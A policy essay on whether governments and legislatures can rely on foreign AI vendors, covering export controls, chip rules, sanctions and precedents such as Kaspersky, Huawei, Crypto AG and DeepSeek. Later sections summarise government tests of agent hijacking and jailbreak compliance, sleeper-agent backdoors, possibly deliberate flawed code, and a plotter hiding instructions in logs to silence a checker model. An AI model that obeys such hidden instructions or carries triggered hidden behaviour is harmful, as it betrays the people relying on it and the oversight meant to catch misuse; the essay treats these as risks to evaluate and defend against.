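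One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, which includes selling the rights to a technology, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. The rule also covers deals that were already under way. The company has to name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Officials therefore learn about a transfer while they still have time to intervene, although registration is not a request for permission. The requirement lasts until a revised list takes effect, and the ministry does not seem to have published one by early December.

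The controls follow the case of Manus, an AI agent company whose sale Beijing blocked even though it had moved abroad. Manus began in China and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. By August, Manus had announced that it would remain independent. 荣 sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. Beijing did not cut off Manus's customers, but a buyer looking for a vendor outside China's control has reason to ask where the vendor's technology and founders come from, as well as where its headquarters is now.

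### Would a vendor in another country have helped?

In June 2026 a foreign ministry could have kept working without a vendor in another country by going back to Opus 4.8 or using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. Any second vendor, even one in the same country as the first, gives some protection against an order aimed at one company.

The law the US government used against Anthropic applies to every American vendor. OpenAI agreed that same month to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that a wider restriction would have met little resistance. If an order covered all American frontier models, a ministry would have to use older American models or a vendor in another country, such as Mistral.

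Washington's power in these cases came from its authority over the vendor. Anthropic has its offices, managers and most valuable property in the United States, and it obeyed within hours. Microsoft had to respect the sanctions on Khan because it is an American company, even though Khan worked in the Netherlands. China's proposal likewise regulates what companies may send out of China. The harm to foreign users came through vendors in the restricting government's own country, which is a good reason to have another vendor elsewhere. None of the cases shows that Washington could order Mistral to stop serving a French ministry, or that Beijing could order Anthropic to stop serving a Japanese one.

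People who fear their own government also need to consider that it could stop them from using a foreign vendor. Export controls are little use for this because they regulate what leaves a country, so the June order would not have affected an American newspaper that used Mistral. But the Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from countries it has designated as foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, though Kaspersky's American customers could still receive updates for about three months. The list of adversaries includes China and Russia but not France, although the Secretary of Commerce can change it. For now, an American opposition party would be safer from such a ban with a French vendor than with a Chinese one, even if the Chinese model were better.

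## Can a government control a foreign vendor through its suppliers and markets?

A government with no authority over a foreign vendor may still have authority over the companies that sell the vendor chips, rent it servers, lend it money or buy its products. The US government has the most power of this kind, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run its largest clouds, and American banks handle payments in dollars. Chavez writes that the power to cut off a service "follows American inputs", so a service owned entirely by Europeans is still exposed to a cutoff if it uses American chips, software or support.

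### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a French company designs an AI chip in Grenoble, has it made in Taiwan by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and installs it in Lyon. The chip never enters the United States, but American export law can still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology. For advanced AI chips, the rule works in four steps.

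1. **The type of chip.** The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some smaller ones. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, manages about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.
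2. **How the factory made it.** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as chip-design software. It also qualifies if a major piece of the factory's equipment is itself the product of such technology. Advanced factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a chip from TSMC qualifies even if every engineer who designed it is French.
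3. **Where it is going.** For advanced AI chips the rule applies to every destination in the world.
4. **Whether it needs a licence.** That depends on the destination, the user and the use. A French company can normally install such a chip in France without a licence, but the US Commerce Department can change the lists.

American police have no authority in Taiwan, but Washington could halt TSMC's factories before long by withholding the American machines, spare parts and software they need. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips made with American equipment for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments to the company that September.

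Chipmakers also have to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for the factories that make and package advanced chips. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

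Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can stop its sales without the foreign direct product rule, but the rule makes Nvidia hard to replace. Even Chinese chips may not be a safe alternative, since the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls on chips to the computing power that data centres sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment.

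Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and officials decide each application case by case. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that work as a linked system. In H100 chips, that is:

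12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

This is a low threshold for a commercial data centre. The licence requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys its chips for Norwegian customers and later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs an American licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

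A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering the country's status in the export control system, and it may blacklist the foreign companies and people involved. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore first said it was studying the details, and adds that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

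American officials already applied a legal test based on headquarters and ownership to direct shipments, and Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* describes their guidance that the test applies in every country outside the United States. The November rule extends the test to customers who only rent computing power and gives American companies an advantage. If Microsoft and Mistral each wanted to put the same chips in the same building in Singapore, only Mistral would need a licence.

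The rule targets China, and France isn't on any of its lists. But the Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A faction in the White House would probably control all three officials. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the president's staff already had a large part in it.

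### What Mistral depends on

Mistral's managers work in Paris under French law, and the company owns a growing amount of computing power. It still needs American companies for much of what it does.

Mistral's chips come from Nvidia. In March 2026 it borrowed about $830 million to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors. The law firm Gide, which advised Mistral, notes that some of the capacity will be available to Nvidia, which makes Nvidia a customer as well as a supplier and shareholder. Mistral also has a 10-megawatt cluster at a Paris site of the American data-centre company Digital Realty (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*).

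Mistral has also used American clouds. Its data-processing terms limited personal data on Google's cloud to Ireland until February 2025, when it added the United States. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, noticed that Mistral changed its notice terms at the same time. It now promises to tell customers when it adds or replaces a data processor, but not when an existing one starts working in another country. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI* lists other American suppliers, including Cloudflare, which handles traffic to Mistral's website and chat service.

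The shareholders are more varied. Samsung led the latest funding round, which raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led the one before. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists the French state bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and many American investors, including Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and funds managed by BlackRock. Washington could forbid the American investors to invest more, but it has no equally simple way to make them run the company.

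Mistral's customers include Airbus, HSBC and ASML, which all do a lot of business in the United States. It also sells to the French armed forces, which don't depend on American customers.

### The agreement with Microsoft

On 21 July 2026, a few weeks after the American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, Microsoft and Mistral announced a multibillion-dollar agreement. News reports said Microsoft would fund Mistral's computing power, but in the companies' own announcement (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026), Microsoft commits to using part of Mistral's European capacity, which is growing by thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Microsoft is therefore more like a large customer than an owner. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, connects Microsoft's choice not to take a new stake with earlier antitrust scrutiny in the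 EU.

Mistral also gets a much larger sales channel. Microsoft's customers can use two of Mistral's models through Microsoft's cloud, or run Mistral's open models in their own data centres, including ones with no outside connection. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised "continuous and assured access" in an interview with Reuters. Microsoft can try to keep this promise, but it would have to obey an American order to cut off access.

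The agreement makes Mistral both richer and more vulnerable. If Microsoft's payments cover a large part of the cost of new data centres, losing them could soon put Mistral in financial trouble. But Microsoft now has billions of dollars at stake, which gives it a reason to lobby Washington against any order that would hurt Mistral. That could restrain an administration that listens to business, though probably not a faction that has already decided to coerce American companies.

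### Which links could Washington break, and how fast?

The table assumes that the United States uses every power it has against Mistral, including sanctions. The times are estimates.

| Link | What an American order could do | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Cloudflare and other online services | End the service | Within days |
| Sales through Microsoft's cloud | Remove Mistral's models | Within days |
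| Microsoft's payments and dollar loans | Block them | Within days or months |
| Nvidia's updates, repairs and spare parts | End them | Within months or years |
| New chips | Stop deliveries at once | Over years, as rivals buy newer ones |
| American investors | Forbid new investment | Over years, from the next funding round |
| Chips already in France | Nothing directly | Not until they wear out |
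| Weights that customers already have | Nothing | Not at all |
| Mistral's authority over its staff and models | Nothing directly | Not at all |

Installed chips keep running because they don't need Nvidia's permission to work. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches or back doors. They do fail, though. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If each fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been:

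220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 0.09, or about 9 per cent

At that rate Mistral would still have about three-quarters of its 13,800 chips after three years without replacements. Actual losses would probably be smaller, since technicians can often restart or repair a faulty machine. Better training methods would also let Mistral do more with its remaining chips. It could keep serving customers and improving its models for years, but it would fall further behind competitors who could buy new chips.

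Washington can more easily stop Mistral's growth outside Europe. In August 2026 Mistral (2026) announced a partnership with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company. The November rule restored licence requirements for Saudi Arabia, among other countries, so any new American chips for the project would need Washington's approval.

### Pressure through money

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments, data and parts tend to grow around a few hubs, because sharing them is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state needs suitable laws and agencies, and the hub's users must have no good way around it. Nvidia's chips and the dollar fit this description well.

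One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena. It could do this because SWIFT kept copies at a data centre in Virginia. The *New York Times* revealed this in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States, so Washington had to negotiate with the EU for them. Chavez notes that the Europeans obtained oversight of each request and limits on the use of the data.

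Europeans had less success at keeping SWIFT open to Iran. In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. The EU, which had its own quarrel with Iran over nuclear weapons, ordered SWIFT to disconnect them that March. SWIFT reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement. In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored American sanctions. This time the EU wanted trade with Iran to continue and had made it illegal for European companies to comply with them. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. SWIFT was a Belgian company under Belgian law, but its member banks could not do without access to dollars.

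In February 2026, the Treasury similarly proposed barring American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. Foreign banks use these accounts to make and receive payments in dollars. The Treasury needed no authority over MBaer, because American banks would have had to carry out the order.

Mistral could face the same kind of pressure through its lenders. About $720 million of its loan for the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre is in dollars. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls it a limited-recourse loan, meaning that the lenders rely mainly on the project for repayment. One of the lenders, BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2014 to handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, so it has reason to be careful. If Washington sanctioned Mistral, BNP Paribas would probably stop dealing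 with it long before a French court decided whether the bank had to.

Governments can also sanction individuals. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that even some European banks were wary of people under sanctions. Mistral's managers could expect similar treatment. They would keep their jobs, their freedom and the protection of French courts, so the pressure would be much weaker than what a French faction could apply, but some might still give in.

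### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted its statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. European companies may not comply with the listed American laws unless the European Commission permits it, and they can sue to recover damages those laws cause.

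Bank Melli Iran's case shows how hard the statute is to enforce. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its telephone and internet contracts with the bank's Hamburg branch. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applied even though no American official had given Telekom an order. But it also told the German court to consider whether reinstating the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses. This test gives the most protection to companies with a lot to lose in America, which are also the most likely to comply with American demands.

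The statute would help Mistral less. It covers only the American laws listed in its annex, which are mostly sanctions on Cuba and Iran and do not include the general export controls on chips. The EU could add those controls, but a European law cannot make Nvidia ship chips that American law forbids it to ship. The statute might help more with banks and cloud companies in Europe, which could cite it as a reason to keep serving Mistral.

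### Retaliation and Europe's chipmaking machines

China has shown that retaliation can work. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by parties already on them (Skadden, *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions*, 2025). Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. The controls would have applied even to some foreign goods with very little Chinese content. After the two presidents met at the end of October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security notice, 2025).

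Europe's position is weaker. The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* argues that Europe's leverage comes from regulation and market access, not infrastructure. American companies hold 70 per cent of the European cloud market. The EU can fine them or exclude them from public contracts, and a 2023 anti-coercion law allows wider trade measures if enough member states agree.

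The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German companies for mirrors and lasers. Without ASML, neither TSMC nor American factories could expand production of Nvidia's chips. The Dutch government decides which machines may leave the Netherlands.

Europe would find this power difficult to use. A ban on exports to Taiwan would hurt ASML's best customers and the factory that makes Mistral's own chips. Machines already in use would keep running, though they need regular service, so the pressure would build slowly. ASML also depends on the United States, where it makes the light sources for these machines. Washington has claimed authority over some foreign chipmaking equipment under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced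 Computing* (2024), although it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. A ban is therefore more useful as a threat. An American administration considering cutting France off from chips would have to take into account how the Netherlands might respond, if the Dutch were willing to take the risk for a French company.

Opposition at home can also stop the US government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and to export some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

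### How separate are the decisions?

Because Mistral is headquartered in Paris, its managers can refuse an American demand without fear of arrest in France. Whether they can withstand the consequences of refusing depends on how long the dispute lasts and what they expect to need from the United States afterwards.

For an American legislature that fears a faction in the White House, the first days of a coup may matter most. A chip embargo would be far too slow to stop Mistral from helping the legislature then. The faction would have to use sanctions or cut off American cloud services, and neither would disable a copy of Large 4 already running on a court's or legislature's own computers. The faction could still seize those computers, wherever Mistral was based. But slow measures can work sooner as threats. A company that needs ten thousand new chips next year might quietly agree today to stop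 serving the president's opponents.

A French ministry guarding against the US government has to plan for a longer dispute. It could expect Mistral to keep operating through a cutoff of several months, and perhaps for a few years on ageing chips. Adding a Canadian or Korean vendor would help if the US pressured only Mistral. It would help much less if the US stopped chip sales to all three countries, because all three vendors train on Nvidia's chips.

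In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk of losing all three vendors rose from 0.003 to about 0.02 if a captured government could bring down both foreign vendors together one time in ten, and to 0.10 if it could do so half the time. One time in ten seems a reasonable guess for a week-long crisis involving vendors like Mistral whose models already run on the user's own machines. Half the time seems closer for a five-year dispute in which both vendors need new American chips.

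## Is depending on foreign vendors a security risk in itself?

If a vendor is beyond a faction's reach, the country's honest officials cannot fully control it either. The vendor may leak the documents it handles, hide harmful behaviour in its model, withhold updates, or obey its own government in a crisis. In the earlier example with invented numbers, moving vendors abroad raised the chance of a leak from 0.42 to 0.63. The country runs these risks every day it uses the vendor, while the faction it is guarding against may never appear.

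Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse the rare danger is. Suppose a stable democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of facing a faction that tries to seize power with AI, and a foreign vendor would foil one such attempt in ten. The vendor then prevents a takeover with a yearly probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Suppose also that the vendor's home government has a 20 per cent chance each year of misusing it. The vendor is worth having only if a takeover would be at least this many times as bad as the misuse:

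0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200

These numbers are guesses too, but they suggest that the objection is strong for critical military systems and weak for routine office work. A takeover is easily 200 times as bad as a leak of letters about parking permits, but not 200 times as bad as the failure of an army's systems during an invasion.

### Kaspersky and the danger of deep access

Antivirus software is a close precedent for an AI agent with wide access to a computer. It works at the core of the operating system, where it can read every file, and its maker updates it constantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons for banning Kaspersky's products from the American market. Kaspersky has to obey Russian law, including requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, and the company did not dispute this. Its software could find sensitive data on American machines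 and send it to where Russian officials could access it. Its staff could also install malicious code, or withhold updates from chosen customers and leave them open to attack.

The Bureau based the ban on Russia's ability to use Kaspersky's products to harm the United States, not on a finding that Kaspersky had done any of this. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards, but the Bureau rejected all the offers. Engineers in Russia would still have written the code, Kaspersky's leaders could have rewritten its data policies at will, and the offers did not address deliberately withheld updates. The Bureau added that Kaspersky could help Russian hackers without planting malware, by telling them which customers were running vulnerable software.

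Some also suspected that Kaspersky's software had been used for spying. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian hackers had stolen secret files from the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), after spotting them through Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky admitted that its software had collected such files in 2014, apparently as suspected malware, but said it had deleted them. According to the Internet Governance Project (2018), an American official testified that there was no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated breaches.

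A hosted AI agent that reads a ministry's email and writes its software has much the same access as Kaspersky's products had, so the Bureau's reasoning would apply to it. The reasoning applies less well to a self-hosted model on isolated computers.

### Huawei and DeepSeek

Australia effectively excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 because of the risk that a foreign government could give a vendor orders that conflict with Australian law. That argument rests on Chinese laws such as the 2017 intelligence law.

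From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and British officials supervised, examined the company's products and source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. But the inspectors had trouble confirming that the code they read matched the code running in British networks.

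In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was the American ban on supplying Huawei with chips, which would have forced the company to use parts that British inspectors could not vouch for. Spies from a third country can also target a foreign vendor. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA broke into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to exploit equipment the company sold abroad.

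The first restrictions on DeepSeek were mostly about data. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the Chinese company's chatbot because DeepSeek had not properly explained what it did with personal information. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems within days. South Korea's regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. This proves careless or improper sharing, but not spying by the Chinese state.

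These complaints concern DeepSeek's own service, not self-hosted copies of its model. Microsoft made this distinction in 2025, when it barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but offered customers DeepSeek's R1 model on Microsoft's cloud.

### American tests of Chinese models

A ministry that hosts a Chinese model itself still has to worry about how the model behaves. CAISI, part of the American standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI's testers ran the DeepSeek models on their own machines.

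One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

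CAISI also counted how often the models repeated false or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 political questions. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such claims as the American ones. TechRepublic reports that in one dataset DeepSeek V3.1's rates were 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

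Any attacker can exploit a model's poor resistance to hijacking, and the weakness doesn't suggest that DeepSeek planned it. The source is also a reason for caution, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests included no French, Canadian or Korean model, so they cannot support a claim about foreign AI in general.

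CAISI's later findings fit that message less well, which makes the whole series more believable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workspace of emails, calendars and documents, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide instructions. For each combination, the testers picked the best of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system then developed attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. No vendor has solved the problem. In a larger exercise that NIST describes, attackers made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and hijacked every one at least once.

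Political bias also varies with the model and the language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* tested Moonshot's model with an expanded set of questions and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a Taiwanese ministry would have much more reason for concern than a Danish one. Bias is most dangerous in a model that advises on foreign policy, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* recommends that national security organisations keep testing models on scenarios from their own work.

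### Could testers find hidden behaviour?

None of the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment tests for harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, lists backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems among the things the centre should assess.

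Hidden behaviour in a model is difficult to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained hidden behaviour into models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. If testers find nothing, the model may be clean, or they may not have tried the signal that triggers the behaviour.

It can also be hard to tell whether a suspicious result was deliberate. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 normally wrote seriously flawed code in 19 per cent of cases, but in 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party line than deliberate sabotage. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. An investigator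 who found a strange action in Kimi K3's logs might therefore never learn whether anyone intended it.

### Crypto AG

The best-proven case of sabotage by a foreign vendor involves Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND intelligence service secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had it sell many customers weakened machines whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. The customers included Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan, but also NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey.

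The BND gave up its stake in Crypto AG in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, using a secret CIA history. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993. Most of the company's employees did not know, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months.

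Crypto AG is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone choosing AI vendors by nationality. Its buyers had picked a vendor from a neutral country, but two governments secretly owned it and were using it to spy on them. The case also weakens the argument that a country should have proof before it rejects a vendor. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG and never bought from it, and waiting for public proof would have taken them fifty years.

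Using a domestic vendor does not eliminate the security risk. In 2020 Russian intelligence was found to have hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including several American government departments.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage around Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop the Ukrainian army from using Starlink to control drones. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk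 had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. Chavez notes that SpaceX did not need an order from Washington to set these limits.

The American government can also withhold services itself. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days while pressing Kyiv to negotiate. An army that depends on an American vendor therefore has to keep on good terms with both the vendor's owner and the president.

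Starlink was still far better for Ukraine than having no such service. The case is awkward mainly because Musk refused service for a lawful attack on an enemy fleet, and a foreign AI vendor would need the same power to refuse in order to stop a faction. A contract could specify when a vendor may refuse, but somebody would have to apply those terms during a war.

### Allies and rivals

| Case | Proven | Suspected or disputed | Legal exposure |
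|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Its owners sold weakened machines for decades | How much other governments knew | Hardly mattered, since the spies owned the company |
| Starlink | SpaceX limited coverage by its own decision | The cut during the 2022 counteroffensive | American sanctions and export controls |
| Kaspersky | Its software collected secret American files | Russian intelligence used it to find them | Duty to assist the FSB |
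| Huawei | Its software had serious defects | Spying or back doors for Beijing | Duty to assist Chinese intelligence |
| DeepSeek | It shared South Korean prompts, and its models were easy to hijack | Deliberate flaws in code | Duty to assist Chinese intelligence |

In the two cases of proven, deliberate action against a customer's interests, the vendor came from a neutral or friendly country. These cases don't show that friendly vendors are more dangerous than Russian or Chinese ones, because countries give friendly vendors more sensitive work and Western secrets are more likely to reach the newspapers. An ally usually has less reason to sabotage its customer and more to lose if it does.

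A rival government has stronger motives than an allied one to misuse its vendors, and a company in Moscow or Beijing has little chance of resisting it in court. This legal exposure alone is a good reason to keep state secrets off Russian and Chinese hosted services. For an allied vendor, legal exposure is a reason to limit the vendor's role and have a substitute ready. A rival's vendor may also fail to protect a country against its own rulers, even if it is independent of them. The rival government might want the faction trying to seize power to win, or want a long and damaging struggle, and could use the vendor to help bring either about.

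### Limiting what a foreign vendor can do

A government can limit how far it trusts a foreign vendor without banning it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain AI models, practices they can improve without owning a frontier model.

A ministry could give different vendors different tasks. If an American model helped with software, a French one with personnel files and a domestic one with diplomatic cables, each foreign government could learn only part of what the ministry was doing. But agents are most useful when they can see email, calendars and files together, so staff would be tempted to give one vendor's agent access to everything. And if a task has only one vendor, it stops when that vendor stops providing service. The ministry would need a spare vendor for each important task, and would have to trust the spare with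 the same files.

A stricter rule would deny any foreign vendor sole control of weapons or secrets. A weapon could require a domestic officer or system to approve whatever the foreign model proposed. The vendor then couldn't launch an attack by itself, but it could still disable the weapon by having the model propose nothing. Shared control doesn't protect secrets, because a single disloyal reader can leak them, so they have to stay off foreign-hosted systems. That is hard to enforce if officials don't know what they have bought. The Bureau worried about companies that sold Kaspersky's software under their own brands, and a domestic AI product may likewise run on a foreign model.

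Independent auditors could check the foreign system before and during its use, but their record with older technology is discouraging. Years of inspections did not settle Britain's doubts about Huawei, and Kaspersky's "transparency centres", part of an openness campaign it began in 2017, did not persuade the American or German governments. Auditors of an open-weight model can test the exact copy a ministry will run, but they can't read its weights as they would read source code. They also learn little about the vendor's hosted service from testing downloaded weights, and CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might give different results there. If the auditors work for the executive, a faction could dictate their findings.

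The calculation at the beginning best fits the log-reading checker described earlier, which can raise an alarm but cannot block an order. If its home government misused it, the country might suffer a leak, a false alarm or a suspicious lack of alarms, but its army would keep working. The logs could still reveal a good deal about military operations, so engineers would have to remove any detail the checker doesn't need. A plotter might also hide instructions in the logs telling the checker to ignore what follows, so it should be a model that does well in hijacking tests. Officials must not treat the absence of an alarm as approval, since the home government might have ordered the checker not to raise one. Limiting the checker to raising alarms reduces the harm it can do, but it also means the checker can't stop a coup unless somebody who receives the alarm is able and willing to act.

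### When security is a pretext

A faction that wanted to get rid of such a checker could use every argument against foreign vendors, many of which are reasonable. Germany's warning against Kaspersky shows how hard it is to judge a government's motives from its behaviour.

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI acted without proof of a concrete threat. The BSI explained that antivirus software has deep access to computers, so it is crucial that users can trust the manufacturer to be reliable and free to act. Kaspersky (2022) replied that the decision was political and not technical.

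Reporters from the Bavarian broadcaster BR later obtained some 370 pages of the agency's correspondence through a freedom of information request. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* reports that the interior ministry had probably pushed for a warning, and that the agency gave Kaspersky three hours to respond to the draft. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who read the papers, concluded that officials had "clearly worked from the result". He would have preferred a general warning about Russian products. A court in Münster had already upheld the warning in April 2022, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. According to Heise's *Kaspersky*, it is the only public product warning the agency has ever issued.

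Most of the signs of a pretext were there, including thin evidence, political pressure, haste and a single target. Yet Russia had just started a war, and the fear was almost certainly sincere. These signs are therefore unreliable, because a sincere government can cut corners and a patient faction using a pretext could follow every rule.

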